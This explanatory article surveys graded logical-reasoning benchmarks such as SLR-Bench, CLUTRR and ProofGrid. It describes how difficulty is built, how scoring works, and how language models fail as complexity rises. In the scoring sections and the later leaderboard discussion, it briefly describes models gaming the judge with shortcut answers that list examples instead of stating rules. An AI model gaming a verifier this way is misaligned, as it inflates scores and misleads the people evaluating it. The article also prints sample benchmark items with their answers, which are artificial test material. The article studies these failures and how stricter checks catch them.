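# Why language models lose accuracy as logical complexity rises: evidence from graded reasoning tasks

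## Graded reasoning tasks and how they are scored

A graded benchmark is a test whose items are arranged in levels of controlled, increasing difficulty. Researchers use these tests to study how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reason. Typically, a model answers nearly every item correctly on the lowest levels, stays fairly accurate for some levels after that, and then loses most of its accuracy within a few levels. The level where this drop begins is called the onset. Designers often group adjacent levels into tiers with names like "easy" and "hard".

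Logical complexity, which rises from level to level, is a loose term for how much logic an item requires. Higher complexity can mean more inference steps, more premises, longer rules, more constraints that must hold together, or a larger space of possible answers to search.

The date of an accuracy curve matters because newer models can solve harder problems. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof. Most published curves come from earlier or much smaller models, so the level of complexity at which a model failed in 2024 is not a fixed limit. The open question is what causes accuracy to fall, wherever the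 fall begins, and why the curve has the shape it does.

### Deduction and induction

Deduction means working out what follows from given rules. Suppose a prompt contains the rule that if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. It also contains the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cara's. Applying the rule once shows that Ann is Cara's grandparent. This requires no knowledge of families, and the reasoning would be the same if a nonsense word replaced "grandparent".

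In an induction task, the model must find a rule that explains the given examples. Suppose Ann is a parent of Bob, Bob of Cara and Dan, Eve of Finn, and Finn of Gus. The examples state that Ann is a "zorb" of Cara and Eve is a zorb of Gus, but Ann is not a zorb of Bob, nor Cara of Dan. "Zorb" could mean grandparent, but the four examples also fit a definition in which X is a zorb of Y if X has a child and Y has none. A fifth example, that Bob is not a zorb of Cara, rules out the second definition. Extra examples eliminate wrong rules, but they also give the model more cases to check each candidate against.

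*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, a deductive test in which every item states its own rules. The paper contrasts it with CLUTRR (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), a test of kinship reasoning that leaves the rules unstated. For example, a CLUTRR story mentions that Alice is Bob's mother and Jim is Alice's father, and the system must name Jim's relation to Bob without ever seeing a rule about grandfathers.

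Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, argue that whether a problem counts as deductive may depend less on its wording than on the premises the test taker already holds. In CLUTRR, for example, a small network in 2019 had to learn from the stories how family relations combine. A current language model has learned this before it sees the first story, so for that model the task is mostly deduction with the rules left unstated.

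### What makes an item harder

A designer can make the one-step question about Ann and Cara more complex by lengthening the chain of reasoning. With the added rules that all of Cara's grandparents have an invitation to her wedding and that everyone with an invitation gets a photograph, it takes three steps to work out whether Ann gets a photograph. The designer can instead put more premises into a rule, so that only grandparents who live in town have an invitation.

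Distractors are statements with no bearing on the answer. Some are harmless, such as a statement that Bob plays the cello. Others are tempting because they support a valid inference. A rule that all grandparents are pensioners applies to Ann, for example, but does not help answer the question about the photograph. Negation requires the reader to interpret missing information. If photographs go only to guests who are not on a list of absentees, the reader has to check the list and decide what it means when a name is missing. Anything the prompt does not establish counts as false under a closed-world assumption and as unknown under an open-world assumption.

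The obvious ways to raise the complexity of an induction task are to add labelled examples and to lengthen the hidden rule. Rule length matters mainly because it increases the number of candidate rules to search. For example, rules about X, Y and one further person Z that use only "is a parent of" can draw on six possible conditions. That gives 15 possible two-condition rules, few enough for a person to check by hand. With five relations there are 30 conditions, which give 435 two-condition rules and 27,405 four-condition rules.

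Some tasks need almost no search but require the model to track a lot of state. For example, twenty guests sit in a row and swap seats forty times, and the model must work out who ends up in seat nine. Each swap is easy to follow, but a single mistake can make the answer wrong. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs by a fixed procedure, is another example. Arkoudas and Batzoglou left it out of their benchmark, partly because they think very long solutions of this kind test bookkeeping more than reasoning.

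Many designs increase several of these sources of difficulty at once. Even CLUTRR, which has a single official measure of difficulty, lengthens the story whenever it lengthens the chain. SLR-Bench, a twenty-level test of rule induction introduced in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025), goes from two labelled examples and a one-condition rule at the lowest level to 32 examples and a five-condition rule at the highest, and its vocabulary also grows. If a model fails at level 14, the level number doesn't show which change was responsible. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) keeps a single ordering rule and increases only the number of people in a queue, from 4 to 1,024. This makes the cause of a failure easier to identify, though a longer queue also means a longer text to read.

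### Where graded tasks came from

Current benchmarks build directly on tests that are only a few years old, such as CLUTRR. Sinha and colleagues generated random family trees, picked a relation to ask about, sampled a chain of facts that implied it, and had crowd workers turn the facts into prose. When they tested people, workers under time pressure scored above 70% on chains of up to three facts and only 40–50% on longer ones, while trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right. People's accuracy can therefore also fall as chains get longer, and the time or effort allowed can affect it. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) still uses the test, with chains of up to ten relations, and includes a recent method that, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, gets 75% of stories with eight to ten relations right.

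RuleTaker varies the number of reasoning steps needed to answer a question. Clark and colleagues generated sets of up to 16 facts and 9 rules in templated English ("Big people are rough"), with questions needing from zero to five steps, and trained a network called RoBERTa on them. A version trained on questions of up to two steps scored 98.8% on two-step questions, 71.1% on three-step questions and 37.2% on five-step questions. A version trained on up to three steps still scored 97.6% on five-step questions. Since one more level of training data nearly eliminated the drop, the results suggest that the drop was due to the limited depth of the training questions at least as much as to any limit on reasoning.

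By 2022 researchers could put such questions to a general-purpose model without training it on the task. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a set of questions with chains of one, three or five steps, distractors, and invented words such as "wumpus" to keep a model from relying on remembered facts. The best model tested, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did well at one and three steps. At five steps its accuracy fell to chance when the sentences ran in the reverse of the order the proof needed. Yet 93.2% of its individual steps were valid in the five-step tests with invented words. Its proofs mostly went wrong when several valid steps were available and it took an unhelpful one, the equivalent of applying the pensioner rule instead of the photograph rule. With true statements about real animals, accuracy did not fall between three and five steps, presumably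 because the model could reach the conclusion from remembered facts.

Arranging material from easy to hard is an older idea that began as a way of training. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) traces it at least to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on networks that learn a simple grammar, but notes that later researchers seriously questioned Elman's conclusions. In one of the paper's own experiments, a network learned to classify shapes better if it spent the first half of its training on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general. Curriculum training changes the model, whereas a graded benchmark only measures it. The two are easy to confuse because the same levels can be used for both, and Helff and colleagues call the levels of SLR-Bench a "curriculum" even when they are only testing.

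### Who takes the test

The RuleTaker networks were trained specifically for their task on many thousands of practice questions. Most later studies measure in-context reasoning, in which the model works out its answer from the prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and no outside tool. Saparov and He, for instance, put eight worked examples before each question and gave the model no other help.

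Models also differ in how much they write before answering. A base model answers directly or after brief text. A reasoning model has been trained further to write a long chain of working first, which is measured in thinking tokens, each a word or part of one. OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. Newer models often have a setting that adjusts the amount of working. In Jiang and Zhai's tests of GPT-5.4 on queues of up to 1,024 people, the model wrote no thinking tokens at the lowest setting and about 2,000 per question at the highest. With 2,048 people, it wrote more than 15,000 at the highest setting. Two curves from models with the same name can therefore reflect very different amounts of reasoning.

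### Scoring

A score is hard to interpret without its chance level, the accuracy that guessing would give. Chance is 50% on RuleTaker's true-or-false questions. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) added an "unknown" option in some datasets, which lowers chance to a third. It is roughly one in twenty in CLUTRR, which has about twenty kinship terms to choose from, and close to zero for a task that requires a written rule. A model can also score below chance. The RuleTaker network trained only on looking up stated facts scored 11.2% on five-step questions, probably because it had learned to treat anything the text did not state as false, which gives the wrong answer to nearly every deep question.

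All-or-nothing scoring counts an item as solved only if every part is right. Tafjord and colleagues trained a model to give both an answer and a proof, and gave a proof no credit unless it matched a reference proof exactly.

| Inference steps needed | Correct answers (%) | Correct proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 1 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 94.4 |
| 4 | 98.7 | 91.0 |
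| 5 | 99.3 | 86.4 |

Both columns describe the same model on the same questions. Scoring only the answers would have produced a flat line. Proof accuracy declines partly because longer proofs contain more places to go wrong, but the strictness of the check matters too. Saparov and He found that their strictest measure, which gave no credit when the model skipped an obvious intermediate step, probably understated its ability.

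Scoring only the final answer has the opposite weakness, because it gives full credit to correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a 2025 manual analysis of olympiad mathematics in which only 12.5% of the correct final answers from OpenAI's o1, and none of those from DeepSeek R1, came with a fully correct solution. In their own tests, the gap between answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy was smaller for the best and largest models, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to the strongest systems now.

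Models also fail in different ways. Suppose a model must write its zorb rule in Prolog, a programming language for logic, so that a symbolic judge (a program that runs the answer and checks it exactly) can test it. A correct answer is `zorb(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).`, where `:-` means "if". If the model leaves out a bracket, or reaches its length limit before it writes any rule, that is a syntactic failure, because the judge has nothing it can run. If it writes `zorb(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Y,Z).`, that is a semantic failure, because the rule is well formed but picks out two people who share a child. If it writes `zorb(ann,cara). zorb(eve,gus).`, it has only listed the positive examples, which a poorly designed judge will accept. This is a shortcut answer, an output that passes the checker without the reasoning the task calls for.

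The word "syntactic" can refer to the wording of a question or the form of an answer. Jiang and Zhai compare a model's answers to "Amy is in front of Bob" and to the equivalent "Bob is behind Amy". They call the rate at which the answers match "syntactic" agreement, which measures sensitivity to wording. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, had 75.2% agreement in one set of tests. Helff and colleagues' "syntax score" is the share of answers that are valid Prolog, so a model can score 100% while getting every rule wrong.

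## A twenty-level test of rule induction

In SLR-Bench, a language model reads a description of some trains, half travelling east and half west, and must write a rule that picks out the eastbound ones. A program runs the rule to check it. The smallest items contain ten facts and the largest around two thousand. Helff and colleagues first circulated the benchmark in 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a major computational linguistics conference.

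### Trains, rules and Prolog

The task belongs to inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that looks for logical rules to explain labelled examples. Each problem gives background knowledge, B, which is a list of facts such as which cars a train has and what colour they are. It also gives positive examples, E⁺, which the rule should cover (here, the eastbound trains), and negative examples, E⁻, which it should leave out. A candidate rule, H, solves the problem if B and H together imply every example in E⁺ and none in E⁻. Conventional systems use a program to search through candidate rules, but in SLR-Bench the language model has to find the rule by in-context reasoning.

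The train puzzle comes from work by the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski in 1980. Helff and colleagues chose it partly because trains have cars and cars have properties, so the rules can require more than a simple lookup. Each property also has only a few possible values (five colours and two lengths, for example), so the designers can calculate how large a problem is.

The model writes its answer in Prolog. A typical rule looks like this:

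`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

In English, a train T is eastbound if T has some car C and C is red. The part before `:-` is the conclusion and the part after it lists the conditions, with a comma for "and" and a full stop at the end. Words that start with a capital letter are variables and can stand for anything, while lower-case words such as `red` name a particular thing or value. A variable keeps its meaning throughout a rule. Adding `car_len(C, short)` to the conditions above would therefore require a single car that is both red and short. To accept a train with a red car and a different, short car, the rule needs a second variable:

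`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, A), car_color(A, red), has_car(T, B), car_len(B, short).`

Even this version accepts a train with one short red car, because A and B can be the same car. Adding `A \= B`, which means "A is not B", would rule that out. A semicolon means "or". Under Prolog's closed-world assumption, a train that can't be proved eastbound from the rule counts as westbound, so the model needs no separate rule for westbound trains.

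### The lowest and the highest level

At level 1 there are two trains with one car each. An item could contain these facts:

```
eastbound(t1).            westbound(t2).
has_car(t1, c1).          has_car(t2, c2).
car_num(c1, 1).           car_num(c2, 1).
car_color(c1, yellow).    car_color(c2, green).
car_len(c1, long).        car_len(c2, long).
has_wall(c1, full).       has_wall(c2, full).
```

The cars have the same position in the train, length and wall type, and differ only in colour. The shortest answer is `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, yellow).`

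Between them, the two cars have five different properties: position 1, yellow, green, long and full-walled. A rule can combine up to four of these, which gives 30 possible rules. *ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same count for level 1. Only the eight rules that include yellow and leave out green are correct for these two trains. The prompt asks for the shortest rule, but the judge would also accept "yellow and long". A model that picked one of the 30 at random would therefore be right 27% of the time at this lowest level.

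A level-20 item has 32 trains with five or six cars each. There are now up to 11 facts about each car, including its roof, load, wheels, windows and passengers, plus one that assigns it to a train. That comes to roughly 2,000 facts. The hidden rule has five conditions, not counting `has_car`, which only links a train to its cars. A rule of the right length would be:

```
eastbound(T) :-
    has_car(T, A), car_color(A, red), car_len(A, short), has_payload(A, barrel),
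    has_car(T, B), has_roof(B, peaked_roof), has_wheel(B, 3).
```

Under this rule, a train is eastbound if it has a short red car carrying a barrel and also has a car with a peaked roof and three wheels. To find the rule, a model has to work out which properties all sixteen eastbound trains share, and which combination of those properties is missing from all sixteen westbound trains. Most individual properties don't distinguish the two groups, because each train has five or six cars and nearly every train has, for example, a short one.

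Naik and colleagues count 251,175 possible rules of up to four conditions at level 20. Testing them one at a time, at 50 to 200 milliseconds each, would take 3.5 to 14 hours. Their count leaves out rules with five conditions, the length of the hidden rule at this level. There are another 2.1 million of those, even counting only rules whose five conditions all apply to the same car.

### How the generator builds an item

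People do not write the items. A program generates each one, starting from the answer:

1. It draws a hidden rule of the length set for the level.
2. It draws a random train, with its cars and their properties.
3. It runs the hidden rule on the train and labels the train eastbound if the rule applies and westbound if not.
4. It keeps the train if the item still needs one with that label, and otherwise discards it. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until there are enough of both kinds.
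5. It writes the prompt, along with a validation program that contains the same facts and labels and can test any proposed rule.

Helff and colleagues illustrate this with the hidden rule "the train has a red car" and an item that needs one positive and one negative example. The generator first draws a train with a red car and keeps it as the positive example. The next train has a blue car, so it becomes the negative example and the item is complete. If the second train had also had a red car, the generator would have discarded it and drawn another.

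The fourth step matters most for long rules, which few random trains satisfy. If the generator chose every property uniformly at random, only about one train in thirty would meet the five-condition rule above, so it would have to generate nearly 500 trains to find sixteen eastbound ones.

The method guarantees that every item has at least one correct answer, but the hidden rule may not be the only one, or the shortest. With the five-condition rule above, there is roughly an even chance that none of the sixteen westbound trains has a short red car carrying a barrel. In that case, the judge will accept the first three conditions alone. Across all their methods, Naik and colleagues found that correct answers had on average between 0.4 and 1.1 fewer conditions than the hidden rules. The rule length set for a level therefore somewhat overstates the length of the rule a model has to find.

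The benchmark has 50 test items at each level, or 1,000 in total, and about 18,000 more for training. Helff and colleagues divide the levels into four tiers of five: basic, easy, medium and hard.

### From a single answer to an overall score

The judge gives each rule two main scores. The OverallScore is 1 if the rule accepts every eastbound train and no westbound train, and 0 otherwise. The PartialScore is the proportion of trains that the rule classifies correctly:

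PartialScore = (eastbound trains accepted + westbound trains rejected) / all trains

A rule at level 20 that gets one of the 32 trains wrong has a PartialScore of 31/32, or 0.97, but an OverallScore of 0. The empty rule `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C).`, which accepts every train, gets a PartialScore of 0.5 on every item because half the trains are eastbound.

The published accuracy figures use the all-or-nothing OverallScore, which treats a nearly correct answer the same as a completely wrong one. For example, Naik and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a conventional search program for the benchmark. On items whose hidden rules had four or five conditions, the program solved 44% but had an average PartialScore of 0.95.

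Helff and colleagues also combine the results into a single number, the Logical Reasoning Level (LRL). It is the sum, over the twenty levels, of the fraction of items solved at each:

LRL = (solved at level 1 / items at level 1) + … + (solved at level 20 / items at level 20)

A perfect model would score 20. Since each tier has five levels with equal numbers of items, the LRL is also five times the sum of the four tier accuracies. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 99% of basic items, 93% of easy, 74% of medium and 45% of hard, which gives 5 × (0.99 + 0.93 + 0.74 + 0.45) = 15.55, compared with the published figure of 15.5.

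The LRL only loosely indicates how far a model gets before its performance collapses, which is how Helff and colleagues present it. o3 had an LRL of 15.5, but it failed about a quarter of the items at levels 11 to 15 and solved nearly half of those above. Models with different strengths can also have almost the same LRL. The thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 10.4, with tier accuracies of 82, 76, 38 and 12%, while the version without long reasoning scored 10.3, with 99, 76, 20 and 10%. The thinking version made more mistakes on the simplest items but did better on the medium ones.

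### What rises with the level

Several settings change as the levels go up:

| Level | Trains | Cars per train | Predicates | Conditions in the hidden rule | Possible rules (up to four conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1–2 | 561 |
| 10 | 12 | 2–3 | 7 | 2–3 | 5,035 |
| 15 | 22 | 4–6 | 9 | 4–5 | 46,937 |
| 20 | 32 | 5–6 | 12 | 5 | 251,175 |

Predicates are the kinds of fact that can appear, such as `car_color`. The last column is the count by Naik and colleagues. Helff and colleagues give a much larger figure for the size of each level, reaching 10⁹¹⁹ at level 20. Their figure is the approximate number of different items the generator could produce, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a high-level item before. The figure does not measure how many rules a model has to consider.

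Two changes at level 6 are not in the table. Up to level 5, the generator makes westbound trains by copying eastbound ones and changing only the facts that matter to the rule, as in the yellow and green example above. The model can then look for what differs between the original and the copy. From level 6 on, the generator draws all trains independently, so they differ in many irrelevant ways.

Also from level 6, a language model helps write 30% of the hidden rules. Its instructions include examples of twenty kinds of rule, many of which go beyond a list of conditions on one car. One requires more green cars than yellow cars, another requires every long car to be red or blue, and a third requires a short car, a long car and another short car in a row. The count of possible rules leaves out most rules of these kinds.

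Because so many settings change together, a fall in accuracy between two levels could come from a larger search, a longer text, longer rules or less familiar kinds of rule. The all-or-nothing score also becomes stricter as the number of trains grows. For example, a rule that classifies 97% of random trains correctly would pass a six-train item at level 6 about 83% of the time, but a 32-train item about 38% of the time.

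Helff and colleagues tried to separate some of these effects by comparing items that differ in one setting. They averaged the accuracy of Meta's Llama base models:

| Setting | Comparison | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Randomly drawn or written with a language model's help, levels 6–10 | 11.0 → 2.5 |
| Number of trains | Four or six, level 4 against level 5 | 35.0 → 30.0 |
| Rule length | 1–2 or 2–3 conditions, level 8 against level 9 | 7.2 → 2.6 |
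| How trains are drawn | Copied or independent, level 5 against level 6 | 30.0 → 20.5 |

Each change made the items harder, but only some comparisons isolate a single setting. Level 9 has both longer rules and two more trains than level 8. Level 6 introduces both independently drawn trains and rules written with a language model's help. The new rules could explain most of the drop at level 6. If models do as badly on them there as the table's first row suggests, making them 30% of the items would by itself lower accuracy from 30% to about 23%. The change in how the generator draws trains would then account for only a few points.

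The comparison between levels 4 and 5 is cleaner because only the number of trains changes. Adding two trains had a modest effect on weak models at these low levels. No published SLR-Bench experiment varies one setting at a time at the levels where stronger models fail, so it is unknown whether the effect is similar for them at level 15.

### Accuracy by tier

Each model had one attempt at each item, with no worked examples in the prompt. Helff and colleagues report these results for models from 2024 and 2025:

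| Model | Basic (%) | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | LRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 93 | 29 | 2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 97 | 90 | 37 | 7 | 11.6 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 93 | 88 | 52 | 13 | 12.3 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 99 | 93 | 74 | 45 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 100 | 90 | 72 | 46 | 15.4 |

GPT-4o, a base model, nearly matched the reasoning models on the basic tier but lost most of its accuracy on the next tier. The two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, lost accuracy about five levels later. The stronger reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5, declined more gradually and still solved nearly half of the hard items.

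Most of GPT-4o's answers on the higher tiers were valid Prolog, so its low scores there come almost entirely from rules that classify trains wrongly. Some reasoning models more often left the answer out or wrote invalid code.

Later scores come from Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, a paper from April 2026 by an overlapping group, and from an undated web page that accompanies it, the *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*. Both use a stricter test. A rule counts only if it still works after the judge renames all the trains and cars, which excludes shortcut answers that merely list the eastbound trains. The web page includes these models:

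| Model | Basic (%) | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 31 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100 | 94 | 37 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 | 74 | 44 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (high effort) | 99 | 96 | 48 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 99 | 85 | 52 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 100 | 98 | 71 | 54 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash has the highest score on the hard tier, but its lead over GPT-5 there is four points, or ten items out of 250, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 is slightly ahead overall.

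GPT-5 scores higher on the leaderboard than in the original paper on the easy, medium and hard tiers, with its easy-tier accuracy rising from 90% to 100%. GPT-5 Mini at medium effort rises from 82% to 98% on the easy tier. The stricter test cannot explain these increases, since it can only lower a score. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because a ten-point difference is 25 items.

Both papers list the cost of running GPT-5 as $103.13, and their costs for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini also match to the cent. This suggests that the researchers scored the same answers twice with different versions of the judge, though they may have just copied the cost figures. However, GPT-5's total output is 16.4 million tokens in one paper and 9.4 million in the other, which is evidence against a single run. Neither paper explains the difference. It affects the conclusions because GPT-5's onset is somewhere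 in levels 6 to 10 according to the original scores and above level 10 according to the later ones.

The leaderboard's newest entries include GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The April 2026 paper includes none of these, so the page probably dates from spring 2026 or later. The leaderboard has no scores for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any Claude model, and no one else appears to have published any. Its top entry, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. The 50% and 54% on the hard tier are therefore the best published results for language models working alone, but newer, larger models may well do much better. Naik and colleagues reached 58% by running a conventional search program first and using a language model only for the items that the program failed.

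### A sharp or a steady decline

Helff and colleagues write in their introduction that performance "declines sharply" as complexity rises, and in their analysis that it "steadily declines" from level to level. Both descriptions fit the data, because some models drop sharply between two tiers while the average across models falls steadily. GPT-4o loses 64 points between the basic and easy tiers, and o3-mini loses 53 between easy and medium. The average score of GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 falls almost linearly across the four tiers, from about 96% to 75%, 41% and 16%. The average falls more gradually because the models fail at different levels.

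Tier averages also obscure differences between levels, because each tier covers five. Naik and colleagues reported accuracy at every level for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The model could try each item up to 32 times, and an item counted as solved if any attempt was right. Accuracy was close to 100% up to level 10 and dropped sharply from level 11 on. It averaged 57.6% on the medium tier and 17.2% on the hard tier. When the model instead received feedback from the judge after each attempt, the averages were 84.4% and 34.4%, but accuracy still began to fall at level 11.

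The settings hardly change between levels 10 and 11. Level 11 has 14 trains instead of 12, and some trains have a fourth car, but the predicates and rule lengths are the same. The larger changes come at level 12, which adds two predicates and longer rules, and at level 13, which adds more cars per train. Fifty items per level are too few to locate the onset precisely, so accuracy might really start to fall at level 12. If it starts to fall at level 11, a small increase in difficulty was enough to trigger the decline, and the cause would have to be something that had been building up over the earlier levels, such as the number of candidate rules or the amount of text.

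## Invalid answers, wrong answers and shortcuts

SLR-Bench gives a model no credit for an item whether its rule misclassifies a single train or it writes no rule at all, so a falling accuracy curve doesn't show why models fail at higher levels. Missing answers would become more common at those levels if models reached their output limit, whereas if finding a rule became too hard, models would usually write valid Prolog that misclassifies trains. Some models also write answers that pass the judge without being rules, which inflates their measured accuracy.

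### Valid rules and correct rules

Helff and colleagues conclude that "the primary barrier to higher performance is semantic", meaning that models can write valid Prolog but pick the wrong rule. Their evidence is the gap between the syntax score (the share of answers that are valid Prolog) and the LRL. Because the syntax score is out of 100 and the LRL is out of 20, the gap looks wider than it is. o3's LRL of 15.5 is 77.5% of the maximum, only 2.5 points below its syntax score of 80%.

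A rule has to be valid before it can be correct. Subtracting the share of solved items from the syntax score therefore gives the share of items on which a model wrote a valid but wrong rule. The table does this for results from the original paper and from the later *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*:

| Model | Results from | Solved (%) | No valid rule (%) | Valid but wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
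| GPT-4o | Original paper | 31 | 0 | 69 |
| o1 | Original paper | 59 | 32 | 9 |
| o3 | Original paper | 78 | 20 | 2 |
| o3-mini | Original paper | 58 | 25 | 17 |
| o3-mini | Leaderboard | 62 | 2 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | Leaderboard | 82 | 0 | 18 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Leaderboard | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| Ministral-3 14B | Leaderboard | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The claim holds for GPT-5 and, in the original paper, for GPT-4o and every other base model except the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, which mostly wrote invalid Prolog. It doesn't hold for o3, the strongest model in that paper, because about nine in ten of its failures contained no valid rule. Ministral-3 14B, a small open model from Mistral, was similar, and when it wrote valid Prolog, the rule was nearly always right.

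Neither source gives syntax scores by level, but the tier accuracies limit how many invalid answers could have come from the lower tiers. o3 failed about 20 of the 500 items in the two lower tiers, so at least 180 of its roughly 200 invalid answers came from the 500 items in the upper tiers. By the same calculation, Ministral-3 14B gave no valid rule on at least 410 of those 500. For these two models, a rise in invalid answers accounts for most of the fall in accuracy.

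### Why some answers were missing

Helff and colleagues suggest that longer outputs on complex tasks "can lead to invalid or missing responses". They don't report a length or time limit or separate missing answers from badly written ones, though the published figures give some clues.

Output length can't fully explain the invalid answers. At its lowest effort setting, o4-mini averaged only 770 tokens per item, yet 9% of its answers were invalid. Ministral-3 14B averaged about 2,700 tokens per item and failed to give a valid rule half the time. Format problems seem more likely in these cases, although an average can hide a few very long outputs.

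Three reasoning models have results in both evaluations. o3-mini's syntax score rose from 75% to 98%, and its total output rose from 4.7 to 15.3 million tokens. o4-mini went from 86% to 97% with about twice the output. Both changes are consistent with a length limit or a lower effort setting in the original evaluation. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B went from 75% to 100% while its output fell by half, which suggests a different cause, possibly repetition. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that gets stuck repeating the same expression. A model in that state produces a lot of text and no answer.

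Almost all the invalid answers from these three models disappeared, but their accuracy hardly changed. o3-mini gained about four points, o4-mini stayed the same and the DeepSeek model lost half a point. Most of the invalid answers had become wrong ones. This supports the semantic explanation better than the gap Helff and colleagues cite, since it suggests that the models would have failed most of those items anyway. The leaderboard has no new result for o3, however, so its true accuracy could be well above 78%.

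Some models also return an empty answer when they fail to find a proof. On 200 logic problems by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, o3 did this 20 times, explaining, for example, that it could not construct a completely correct proof. For one of these problems, it wrote that a full solution would take several hundred lines, but DeepSeek's R1 solved it in 62. A judge that sees only the final answer would record these 20 cases as invalid output rather than as failures to find a proof.

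### Finding the first error in a proof

Those 200 problems come from ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks on which Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models released from late 2024 to 2026. Its proof-writing tasks require a proof that a program can check line by line. The program can identify where a proof first goes wrong, so these tasks give much more detail about failures than SLR-Bench does.

Most of the proofs are in NDL, a small language that the prompt explains in full, with examples. Suppose the premises are "if A then B" and "if B then C", and the task is to prove "if A then C". A proof would look like this:

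```
assume h := A {
  B BY mp on premise-1, h;
  C BY mp on premise-2, B
}
```

The proof assumes A, derives B from A and the first premise, and then derives C from B and the second premise. `mp` stands for modus ponens, the rule that "if A then B" and A together give B. The braces mark how far the assumption extends, so the whole block proves "if A then C". The checker tracks what the proof has established so far and rejects any step that relies on anything else.

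A strict checker also rejects proofs for trivial reasons. In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a sound strategy in English, but its proof failed because it grouped terms incorrectly. NDL parses `P & Q & R` as `P & (Q & R)`, so the left half is `P`, but Gemini used `P & Q`. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second, more lenient checker that fixes missing brackets and semicolons, ignores double negations, and accepts "B and A" where the proof needed "A and B". It still stops at any step whose conclusion doesn't follow.

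The easiest proof-writing task has 400 problems. Most involve three basic statements or fewer, so there are at most eight combinations of true and false to consider. The shortest correct proof that any model found was typically 19 lines long. The table compares this task with a harder one, in which each problem is about a faulty circuit:

| Model | Easy task, strict (%) | Easy task, lenient (%) | Circuit task, strict (%) | Circuit task, lenient (%) |
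|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 30 | 57 | 0 | 2 |
| o3 | 53 | 80 | 6 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 92 | 3 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 12 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 44 | 94 |

On the easy task, the lenient checker raised accuracy by an average of 19 points. GPT-4o gained only 5 points because its proofs usually had deeper problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 6 because it had few mistakes left to fix. Models in between gained the most, since they often found the right argument but wrote it down badly. The choice of checker can also matter a lot on the circuit task, where GPT-5.2 solved 12% of the problems when small mistakes counted against it and 87% when they didn't.

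When a proof failed even the lenient check, Arkoudas and Batzoglou recorded the first error as one of six types:

- grammar that the checker couldn't repair, such as constructions that don't exist in NDL
- a step that relies on a statement the proof hasn't established
- a rule applied to the wrong kind of statement, as when Grok-4 tried to draw a conclusion from "if B then A" and "not B"
- an assumption that isn't a formula
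- a conclusion other than the one the step or the proof needed
- a name that the proof never defined

The mix of errors changes as models improve. In a related task, where models had to fill gaps in unfinished proofs, most of GPT-4o's first errors were grammatical. Grammatical errors made up roughly 30% to 60% of first errors for models in the middle of the ranking, and GPT-5.2 made none. The errors that remain in the strongest models are mostly logical. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that models first learn what a proof looks like, then learn to follow the rules of the language, and only then reach the limits of their reasoning.

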